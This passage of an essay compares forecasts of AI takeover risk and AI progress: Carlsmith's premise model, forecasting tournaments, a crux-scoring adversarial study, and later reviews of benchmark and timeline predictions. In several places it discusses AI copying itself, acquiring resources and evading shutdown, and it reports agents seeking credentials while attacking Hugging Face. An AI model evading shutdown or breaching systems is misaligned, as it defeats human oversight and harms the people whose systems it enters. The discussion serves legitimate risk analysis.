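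The survival calculation has the same faults as the sceptical one. Carlsmith points out that humanity might survive even if not all three conditions hold, for example if AI arrives within 20 years but researchers control it anyway. If humanity had a 30% chance of surviving when at least one condition fails, its total chance of survival would be about 46%, double the original answer.

The forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* explains that listing many separate routes to disaster can also mislead. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each make disaster 65% likely. But if people tend to say 10% when they mean 2%, the chance of disaster is really 18%. If the routes share a cause, so that they mostly happen together or not at all, the chance that at least one happens is lower still.

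Carlsmith's premises describe 5% of futures, in which everything goes wrong in one particular way. Soares's conditions describe 22.5%, in which everything goes right. A person could accept both figures, because they leave 72.5% of futures in which some things go wrong and others go right. The sceptical calculation, based on Carlsmith's premises, treats nearly all of those futures as safe, and the alarming one, based on Soares's conditions, treats them all as disasters. The most important question is therefore how often people can make some mistakes, but not every mistake, and still avoid disaster, which neither calculation estimates.

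### A sceptic who starts from the consensus

Logan Zoellner reaches a low estimate of the chance of doom, 2–20%, without multiplying the probabilities of separate steps. He gives it in *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many people are alarmed about AI. The arguments he calls bad are long lists of claims with little evidence, which he ignores completely because anyone could produce an equally long list for the other side. He considers it a weak argument to reason that AGI will be powerful, that powerful systems can do unpredictable things, and that AGI could therefore doom everyone.

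He starts from 13%, the figure on the prediction market Manifold, which he takes to be the consensus. He counts all the weak arguments together as one bit of evidence, which doubles the odds. He says this raises the probability to 30%, but the correct figure is 23%, because doubling odds of 13 to 87 gives 26 to 87. He presents the calculation as generous because it assumes that nobody betting on the market had ever heard that AGI might be dangerous.

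Zoellner's result depends almost entirely on his starting probability. One person who replied to him thought the arguments for survival were just as incomplete, and started from about 50% because nothing like AGI has ever happened before. The same bit of evidence, which doubles the odds, would take that person to 67%. Zoellner's objection to long arguments is only partly right. Each extra step that has to be true adds a chance of being wrong, as in Carlsmith's calculation, but many details in a long argument only explain it and don't have to be true for the conclusion to hold.

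Zoellner describes a probability of 2–20% as very low. Carlsmith's original estimate of 5% falls within that range, but he called it "disturbingly substantive". They may disagree less about the probability than about how worrying it is.

### How much of the total depends on timing

Carlsmith's 65% for the arrival of APS systems by 2070 now looks too low. APS systems need not be AGI, because they only have to beat the best humans at some of the tasks that bring power, and AI agents in 2026 already plan long projects and break into companies' computers. Raising the 65% to 100% increases his final estimate from 5.1% to 7.9%. The table shows the final estimate when each premise in turn is set to 100% and the others are left unchanged.

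| Premise treated as certain | Carlsmith's total | Product of the superforecasters' medians |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| APS systems are possible by 2070 | 7.9% | 0.3% |
| Incentives to build them are strong | 6.4% | 0.2% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build | 12.8% | 0.4% |
| Damage exceeds $1 trillion | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| Damage grows into a takeover | 12.8% | 4.2% |
| Takeover is an existential catastrophe | 5.4% | 0.5% |

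Timing matters less to Carlsmith's estimate than whether AI is hard to make safe and whether the damage would grow into a takeover, and it hardly matters to the superforecasters' estimates. Companies now compete to sell agents, so the incentives are also close to certain. Treating both timing and incentives as certain raises Carlsmith's total to 9.9%, and further news about timing or demand can't raise it more. A forecaster who goes well above 10% would also have to be more pessimistic about AI's goals or about people's ability to stop it.

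Paul Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within one year at about one in three, and the chance of takeover in that time at nearer 10% than 1%. If takeover requires superintelligence, the 10% figure implies roughly a 30% chance of takeover once superintelligence exists, and within the same year. Carlsmith's 2021 numbers imply about an 8% chance once APS systems are possible, with decades for it to happen. Christiano's figures are rough, but the two men clearly disagree about more than dates.

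However, shorter timelines can make the later premises more likely. Carlsmith notes that faster progress leaves less time to learn from early failures and correct them. Zoellner puts the probability of doom below 1% if AGI arrives after 2040, because he assumes that people who had lived with nearly human-level AI for another decade would have worked out how to control it. Soares would also give humanity much better odds if AGI came after 2070.

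Suppose a forecaster who expects AGI within three years raises the chance that safe systems are much harder to build from 40% to 60%, the chance of a trillion dollars of damage from 65% to 75%, and the chance that this grows into a takeover from 40% to 55%. With arrival certain and Carlsmith's other numbers unchanged, the total is

1 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.75 × 0.55 × 0.95 = 19%

In this invented example, the certainty that AI will arrive adds about three percentage points to the probability of takeover, and having so little time to prepare adds eleven. A sceptic could accept the first increase but dispute the second. An AI that arrived in 2028 would also have fewer robots and automated factories to take over than one that arrived in 2050, which is a reason to lower the chance of takeover when timelines are short.

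## Why forecasters with the same evidence disagree

Carlsmith and the superforecasters judged the same premises, but leaving ethics aside, their answers differed about tenfold. Reading the superforecasters' reasons barely changed Carlsmith's mind. Robert Aumann proved a theorem that makes such disagreements look odd. As *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains, perfectly rational people cannot disagree if they start from the same priors (the probabilities they hold before looking at the evidence) and all know each other's conclusions.

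Real people start from different priors, as Zoellner and the person who replied to him did, so they can still disagree widely after seeing the same evidence, even if no one has made a mistake.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought superforecasters together with specialists. The specialists included well-published AI researchers, graduate students with backgrounds in synthetic biology, and think-tank staff who study threats to humanity in general. Participants worked in teams and had incentives to share persuasive arguments. These were the median forecasts for AI:

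| Event by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | 12% | 2.13% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts were more worried than the superforecasters about every cause of extinction, including nuclear weapons and disease, but the gap was much wider for AI. Neither group persuaded the other much. The two groups often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years, so differences in near-term expectations were probably not the main reason for the gap over AI.

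Some readers blamed the format. Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about extinction from AI before, and that a couple of months of discussion, shared with a dozen other questions, was too little. One participant complained that the team discussions had gradually stopped. The institute ran a second study partly to find out whether more time and better-informed opponents would make a difference.

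### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The journal *Risk Analysis* later published the work as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg and Karger, 2025).

The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had argued well for their forecasts. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended many of them. The organizers expected everyone in the concerned group to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%.

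"Existential catastrophe" here meant only human extinction or a collapse that kept either the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left people alive and the economy growing would not count.

The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31, with pay for up to ten hours a week. The sceptics did background reading and could question specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they had to summarize each other's views and look for cruxes. These are the probabilities they gave to existential catastrophe from AI by 2100:

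| | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The sceptics' median estimate rose but their mean fell, so it isn't clear that they became more worried. In the concerned group, six people lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs, but three of the six said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one gave a reason that sounds like a point from the debate, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared.

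People who take part in adversarial collaborations don't usually give up their views. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* covers scholars who had worked with their opponents on various questions. About 34% reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and about 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars could often run an experiment together, which forecasters can't do to settle a disagreement about the year 2100.

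Misunderstanding does not explain much of the gap either. By the end, each group could state the other's best arguments roughly as that group would have. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed one exception. When the sceptics summarized the case for worry, they left out the concerned group's view that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. The omission matters because Soares made the same argument against Carlsmith, but a sceptic who had remembered it would hardly have raised their forecast from 0.1% to 20%.

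### How the study scored cruxes

Rosenberg and colleagues wanted questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's minds about the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100. They and the participants came up with about 250. Participants spent around ten minutes each on 33 of these, and around an hour each on four that the organizers had worked out in more detail. For each question, participants estimated the probability that the answer would be yes, and the probability of existential catastrophe if it was. The researchers then calculated the implied probability of catastrophe if the answer was no.

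One score, the value of information, measures how much an answer would reduce a person's uncertainty on average. Call the catastrophe *U* and a yes to the question *C*. Uncertainty about something with probability *p* is

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

which is zero for a person who is certain and highest at 50%. The share of a person's uncertainty that the answer would remove is then

1 − [P(C) × H(P(U|C)) + P(not C) × H(P(U|not C))] / H(P(U))

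A question can score very low and still change a person's forecast by several percentage points. For example, a forecaster might give the catastrophe a 20% chance and think there is a 35% chance that AI will be copying itself and avoiding shutdown by 2030. She would raise her forecast of the catastrophe to 28% if that happened and lower it to 15.7% if it didn't. This question would score 2.1%, on a scale where knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen scores 100%.

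The other score, the value of discrimination, measures how much closer an answer would bring two people. One pair, a sceptic with the alias Blake and a concerned participant with the alias Yael, started at 0.2% and 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. They considered whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade being switched off. If the answer was yes, Blake would stay at about 0.2% while Yael would rise to 30.5%. If it was no, Yael would fall to 19.4%. Pooling their views gives a yes a 22% chance, so the gap they should expect afterwards is

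0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 = 21.6 points

That is about 5% smaller than before, and no other question did more to bring the groups together. It was the best question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs. A yes would move Blake and Yael further apart, but they expect to converge because the likelier answer is no, which would reassure Yael.

### The questions that mattered

The table gives each group's median answers. Each figure is a separate median, so the numbers in a row need not fit together exactly.

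| Event by 2030 | Chance of a yes: concerned / sceptics | Concerned group's risk estimate: if yes / if no | Sceptics' risk estimate: if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
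| The tournament's median superforecaster gives AI extinction at least 5% | 30% / 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.1% |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% / 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

Each group would learn most from seeing its own side change its mind. The study's researchers think this is mainly because people assume that colleagues they trust would change their minds only in response to important news, though deference could also play a part. Superforecasters changing their minds would sway the concerned group somewhat, but the median sceptic would not change their view if the safety researchers changed theirs. Paul Christiano is one of the five safety researchers named in the question, and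 his forecasts of November 2026 make a yes less likely.

Economic growth was not a useful crux because participants thought that 4% growth would be unremarkable, or that it had no clear connection with the risk. Knowing how fast AI will spread through the economy, however important for other reasons, would therefore not have resolved their disagreement about the risk. Mathematics was not a useful crux either, because although the sceptics thought AI more likely to solve novel problems than the concerned group did, neither group thought it would matter much. By their own account, then, mathematical breakthroughs like those of 2026 should have left most of the gap between the two groups.

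The sceptics said demonstrations of harm would change their estimates. If two separate AI-caused disasters killed large and growing numbers of people, their median estimate would rise from about 0.1% to 1.3%. Such figures can be unreliable, though. The concerned group's median estimate after two such disasters was 37% in the ten-minute version but 17% in the one-hour version, which was lower than their estimate if the disasters never happened.

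The question about METR is still open. OpenAI's agents sought login details and infrastructure when they attacked Hugging Face, but METR did not conclude in its account of the attack that they could keep running while people tried to switch them off. People could also disagree about what would count. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's LessWrong post asked whether an AI would only have to rent computers from several companies, so that one copy could replace another, or would have to break into secure private computers, which is far harder.

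No single question explained more than a small part of the gap. The study doesn't show how much the questions would explain together, because nobody gave forecasts that assumed several answers at once. A low forecast also limits how much a sceptic can expect to change their mind. If their forecast is 0.1%, they can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of it rising to 1% or above, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

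### Over a thousand years

The groups' forecasts were much closer when the organizers asked about the next 1,000 years and a wider range of bad outcomes. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance that AI would cause human extinction, halve the population or leave people with very low well-being, while the median sceptic gave 30%.

This changed both the period and the outcomes. A separate question, about the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of people within some five-year period before 2100, helps to separate the two effects. The median answer was 32% among the concerned forecasters and 1% among the skeptics. The gap was still huge with a somewhat wider definition of disaster and a 2100 deadline, which suggests that the longer period accounted for most of the narrowing.

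Both the sceptics and the concerned group thought AGI would probably come this century. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant intellectual domains, and the concerned group gave 88%. They disagreed about how soon AI would then displace humans as the main force deciding what happens. The concerned group's median date was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still needed people, and some thought AI would need strong physical abilities as well.

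That question is a poor measure of takeover because it would also count a future in which people willingly followed the advice of AI that had their interests at heart. The study's main question, meanwhile, leaves out most of what many people fear. One commenter on the institute's summary thought the main question covered only about a quarter of the AI takeovers he expected to be catastrophic, because in the others the economy would boom and some humans would survive. A sceptic could therefore answer 0.12% to the main question and still think takeover considerably more likely.

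Many sceptics didn't find their numbers reassuring, either. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance that 60% of humanity would die just as they would to a 25% chance.

### Which past events are comparable

The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from what happened to other species, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, a newsletter from the careers organization 80,000 Hours, also reports Ezra Karger's impression that sceptics see the world as more resilient.

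Anyone who uses either comparison is already assuming much of what the two groups dispute. If AI is a technology like electricity, the history of technology is the right guide, and it contains no extinctions. If AI is more like a rival species, the record is grim. One commenter, who found the second kind of argument more persuasive and was thinking of colonialism and empire, admitted that the analogy was weak because people get to design AI. Mammoths, for example, had no influence over what humans wanted. The comparison with electricity is imperfect too, because no earlier technology could make plans or do research.

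A forecaster who is unsure which comparison fits has to mix them. Suppose the technology comparison implies a 0.1% chance of catastrophe this century and the species comparison a 50% chance:

| Weight on the species comparison | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.1% |
| 1% | 0.6% |
| 0.04% | 0.12% |

The numbers are invented, but they show how much confidence a very low forecast requires. To stay at 0.12%, a sceptic would have to give the species comparison a weight of about 1 in 2,500. Disputing the 50% would be a better defence. Many of the extinctions that followed the arrival of humans took far longer than a century, so a sceptic can accept the comparison and still think 2100 is too soon.

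### The burden of proof

Dan Williams thinks sceptics are right to begin with doubt. "Crazy things rarely happen", he writes, and the people he is answering predict the largest and fastest transformation in history within a few years. A commenter on the institute's summary made the same point by listing things nobody has ever built, such as AGI or supply chains that could run without people. Sceptics can cite that record, but anyone who expects a break with it has to give reasons, which may be why the concerned group relies so much on theory.

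Williams finds none of the sceptical arguments he knows of decisive, so he says a responsible sceptic has to allow that the alarmed people may be right, and that this possibility should weigh heavily when societies decide what to do. The burden of proof, in his sense, is a reason to start with a low probability, but not to ignore later evidence or treat a low probability as zero.

A lack of evidence for a disaster is different from evidence against one. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* recommends that policymakers ask two extra questions: how strong is the evidence that a given harm will happen, and how strong is the evidence that it won't? Someone might assign 5% to the evidence for a catastrophe and 50% to the evidence against it, and leave the other 45% as unknown. The risk could then be anywhere from 5% to 50%, and a single number would hide that range.

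Much of what the sceptics said, such as that the arguments for danger were theoretical and lacked real examples, is a reason to doubt an estimate of 20% but doesn't justify an estimate as low as 0.12%. Their best evidence against the danger was that killing everyone is extremely hard, since people are so numerous and live in so many places. This is a good reason to doubt extinction, but a much weaker one to doubt takeover.

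### How far to trust a long argument

The concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics considered a poor way to forecast. One commenter, a superforecaster who was not in this study, defended the sceptics by pointing to academic philosophy, where many arguments have plausible premises but convince hardly anyone except the people who make them. He thinks that if clever, careful people spend weeks on an argument and remain unconvinced, its defenders should become less confident in it.

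Other commenters objected that the organizers had picked these people because they were sceptical, which makes failing to persuade them weaker evidence than failing to persuade randomly chosen superforecasters. He replied that the 2022 superforecasters had not been chosen for scepticism and had barely changed their estimates either. One of the two specialists in the sceptical group also thought the result was informative, because people who start with low estimates can still raise them by a few points when they discover flaws in their reasoning. These replies are fair, but the 2022 participants had much less time to spend on AI, and nobody has yet given a random sample of superforecasters 80 hours to study it.

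A commenter also asked whether concerned people trust long arguments in general or only about AI. If they trust them only about AI, they may be making an exception for a conclusion they already like. The institute wants to test this on other topics. Sceptics need to be consistent too, since their leading argument was that extinction requires a long series of doubtful steps.

### How each side explains the other

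Sceptics often say that the AI safety field attracts people who were already worried. One participant complained that the concerned group spent too much time in silos, imagining doom. The superforecaster quoted above added that AI safety researchers have a motive for worrying, because if they are right they may be among the most important people who ever lived, whereas a superforecaster loses little by raising a forecast from 0.1% to 2%.

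Selection of this kind clearly affected the forecasts. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a median of 3% for extinction, while the concerned group, which the organizers picked for its views, began at 25% for a slightly broader outcome. The 25% therefore doesn't represent what experts in general think. Selection also explains why the sceptics' 0.1% was below the 0.38% given by the tournament's superforecasters. But it doesn't show who is right, because the size of a risk doesn't depend on who chooses to study it.

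The concerned side usually says the two groups disagree because superforecasters don't know enough about AI. Some superforecasters agreed. On a question about the price of computing power, one described "operating completely outside of my area of expertise". Lack of expertise could well affect forecasts of what AI will be able to do in a few years, which are easier to check, but it is a weaker explanation for the disagreement about catastrophe. The sceptics studied the arguments for weeks and could restate them. Two were specialists, and the group agreed with the other side that very capable AI would probably arrive this century.

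The better criticism of superforecasters is that nobody knows whether their skill extends this far into the future. When Good Judgment compared them with other forecasters in a six-year online competition, the average question stayed open for only 214 days. Several of the participants concerned about AI also had good records on short-term questions.

Rosenberg and colleagues also noticed that the sceptics spent longer on each question and were better at meeting deadlines, which may mean they were more conscientious. Some early readers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. These ideas would need to be tested in another study, since this one had only 11 people on each side.

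### Whether people update mainly towards alarm

In November 2026, Tadepalli called people's reactions to AI news "suspiciously asymmetric". When METR published its assessment of Anthropic, people posted that it made them feel physically ill. He thinks they are changing their forecasts too quickly, and he separately has technical doubts about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

This charge can be made precise, because a forecaster's present probability should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold after the next piece of news, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose someone gives a SAR by the end of 2028 a 40% chance, and thinks there is a 25% chance that METR will report a dramatic speed-up, which would raise their estimate to 70%. Then a report without one has to lower it to 30%, because 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.4. Anyone who would raise their estimate after the first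 report but not lower it after the second is reasoning badly.

One large change in a forecast can't show whether people do this. Lifland and colleagues changed their forecasts a lot in November. In August even Kokotajlo, who expected a SAR soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and now they all think it likely in 2027. A change that large is a proper response to a result they had considered very improbable, provided they also adjust their forecasts when the news is unremarkable.

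On the whole, alarmed forecasters have revised their estimates in response to new evidence. The AI 2027 team's median forecasts moved later during 2025. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reported that measurable progress was running at only about 65% of the pace in the team's scenario. Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the very fast progress he had thought possible that year had not happened. After METR's report, Davidson changed his view a lot on how soon AI would automate AI research, but only moderately on whether an intelligence explosion would follow. In the 2023 study, every concerned participant who changed their estimate became less worried.

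These forecasters publish their numbers, and Tadepalli's charge may be truer of the many who don't. Valentine, who posts on LessWrong, made a similar complaint from inside the worried community. *Consider chilling out in 2028* (Valentine, 2025) compares the mood there to a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to rise forever. In Valentine's account, people always expect AGI soon, and each time it fails to arrive they push the date back a little and stay as frightened as before. Valentine proposed that if things feel much the same in 2028, the community should seriously reconsider its focus on doom. The test is vague, since Valentine did not define "much the same", but people who accept it commit in advance to noticing when nothing happens.

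The study's finding about peers suggests another way to overreact. Mowshowitz collected an impressive list of people who changed their minds after METR's report, many of whom were responding to the same document and to each other. A forecaster who had already taken the report into account, and then changed their forecast again because many respected colleagues had changed theirs, would be counting much of the same evidence twice.

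## Whose forecasts of AI progress have held up

Most forecasts of AI progress for dates since 2022 have been too low. Superforecasters badly underestimated AI's test scores, and specialists did somewhat better. The best-known overestimates came from the heads of AI companies.

### Superforecasters and specialists

The 2022 tournament on existential risk asked 172 questions, of which 38 had known answers by 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

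| What happened | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Top score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Top score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Top score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Specialists gave these results about two and a half times the probability that superforecasters did. But across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Superforecasters were closer on green technology, for example. They expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and specialists expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Perhaps specialists tend to expect fast progress in whatever field they work in, and they did better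 on AI because progress there was fast.

Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. This is mildly encouraging for the AI Futures Project, which got several of its 2027 dates by extending recent trends. But simple rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly, and AI research in 2026 doesn't fit either description.

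### Todd's comparison

The institute's ongoing panel, LEAP, has also predicted slower progress than occurred. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared its forecasts with results up to October 2026. He sits on the panel and scored his own forecasts too.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath (very hard problems with checkable answers) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
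| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

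Todd expected more progress on both tests than most of the panel did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* also reports that only the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems by 2030. By Todd's figures, AI was most of the way to that score four years before that date.

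Todd argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and critics accused him of believing company hype. He now thinks he was too cautious. AI progress had sped up in 2024, but he couldn't tell whether this would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old and the new. He also misjudged how steady progress affects test scores. Going from 2% to 4% takes about as much improvement as going from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees a score rise from 2% to 4% may expect 6% next, but the same amount of progress again would bring it to 8%.

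People who already expected AGI soon did better on tests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored 421 people who answered a survey by the AI Digest, a newsletter and website. Most were fairly new to AI work. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly. These were their median forecasts for the end of 2025:

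| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; a human expert scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
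| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

This group's forecasts were roughly right on the tests and far too low on revenue, even though one would expect them to be the most likely to exaggerate. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for its models' chemical and biological knowledge from medium to high, which it did.

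However, respondents who expected human-level machines after 2030 made forecasts about as accurate as those of respondents who expected them sooner. Someone can expect high test scores and still think AGI is far off. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, who disagree mainly about how much progress towards AGI a high score indicates. Erdil could predict every benchmark correctly and still expect full automation in 2040.

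### The surprise in mathematics

In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences answered a survey about future milestones. Todd reports that their median date for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026, about 28 years before that date, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. Todd adds that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

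Hardly anyone else did well on this question either. The LEAP experts gave a 20% chance that AI would solve, or significantly help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040, according to Bazir's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*. Todd put the chance by the end of 2027 at 7%. Even in the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave it only a 5% chance of happening that year, according to Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026). Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, was one of the few who predicted it, in July 2025. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of claims about AI, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

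These forecasts all missed in the same direction, which is hard to attribute to bad luck, even though one in twenty events given a 5% chance should happen. Todd says he had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. Many sceptics had relied on the same gap, which turned out to be small in mathematics.

### Growth and jobs

Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have had no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Both alarmed and bearish forecasters expected this, so it is evidence only against those who thought that scores like these would transform the economy immediately.

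Epoch AI's article quotes Dwarkesh Patel's view that models are becoming more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Data on GDP and employment support his view, but AI revenue doesn't, because it has exceeded even the *AI 2027* scenario's projection. The scenario projected that the largest AI company would have annual revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Todd's forecasts have not usually been too optimistic, but his forecast of $225 billion in combined revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may be.

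### Company leaders and older promises

Some of the most confident forecasts have failed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website without named authors, had settled five well-known predictions by September 2026 and marked four as missed. Elon Musk had predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had said that AI would be writing 90% of code by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman had expected agents to join the workforce that year. Geoffrey Hinton had forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021. The fifth prediction, that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, was marked correct. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance.

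Todd judges company leaders more kindly, as only a little too optimistic. He thinks anyone who took "in six months" to mean "in six to 18 months" would have done pretty well. That adjustment works for Amodei's forecast, at least inside his own company, where Claude was writing more than 80% of new code by May 2026, but not for Hinton's, whose deadline passed five years ago.

The Ledger and Todd give opposite impressions of the same period largely because they use different kinds of predictions. The Ledger picks the ones that got the most attention, which moderate predictions seldom do. Todd mostly compares numerical forecasts from surveys, where people have less reason to be dramatic.

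Failed predictions of AGI go back much further. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) quotes Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, who wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. That same year I. J. Good, who came up with the idea of an intelligence explosion, thought an "ultraintelligent machine" would probably be built before 2000. Marvin Minsky, another founder, said in 1970 that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. The archive includes only failures, so it can't show how often bold forecasts come true. But it does show that brilliant people close to the research have been wrong about AGI by decades, which is worth remembering when citing the 2054 survey.

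### How *AI 2027* has fared

*AI 2027* contains many checkable predictions, and its authors have graded them by pace. If a change took a year and a half instead of the predicted year, the pace was 67%. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace on measurable predictions at about 65%. In July they added that newer data suggested about 75%.

The overall figure hides large differences:

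- OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year by the end of 2025, slightly more than the $18 billion that the scenario predicted.
- Scores on SWE-Bench Verified had reached only 74.5% in mid-2025, when the scenario had them at 85%.
- AI's contribution to AI research was well behind. This was mainly because the authors had come to think that it started lower than they believed when they wrote the scenario.
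- Time horizons were at 104% of the expected pace on one curve and 66% on another. The slower result comes from the graph that the team originally shared, which contained an error.

The scenario's non-numerical predictions were often accurate. It predicted that in 2025 personal-assistant agents would struggle to find users while coding agents began to change programming, and its authors reasonably count both predictions as correct. It did worse on mid-2026. Lifland and colleagues wrote in August that China apparently had not merged its AI companies' projects, as the scenario had predicted it would, and that Anthropic and OpenAI were less secure than the scenario's fictional company.

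By then the team put the pace at 70–90%, depending on which measures it included and how it averaged them. It had dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so part of the improvement since February may come from removing that SWE-Bench miss. The team also wondered whether its largest error, on public interest in AI, came from picking a poor measure. That may well be true, though forecasters seldom question the measures on which they did well.

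The scenario goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after its publication in April 2025. At 65% of that pace, this would happen 32 to 51 months after publication (21 ÷ 0.65 and 33 ÷ 0.65), or from late 2027 to mid-2029. A February update moved this range to mid-2028 to mid-2030 to account for slower expected growth in computing power and staff numbers.

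Progress at 65% or 75% of the scenario's pace doesn't mean that its forecasters overestimated the pace by that much, since 2027 was their mode and not their median. The scenario was one of the better predictions of the following year and a half, and most others predicted slower progress than actually occurred.

### Dates that moved later and then earlier

The AI Futures Project has published its members' past median forecasts, which few forecasters do. Most of the table comes from its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The group defines AGI as TED-AI, although the oldest entries use looser definitions.

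| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | Unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

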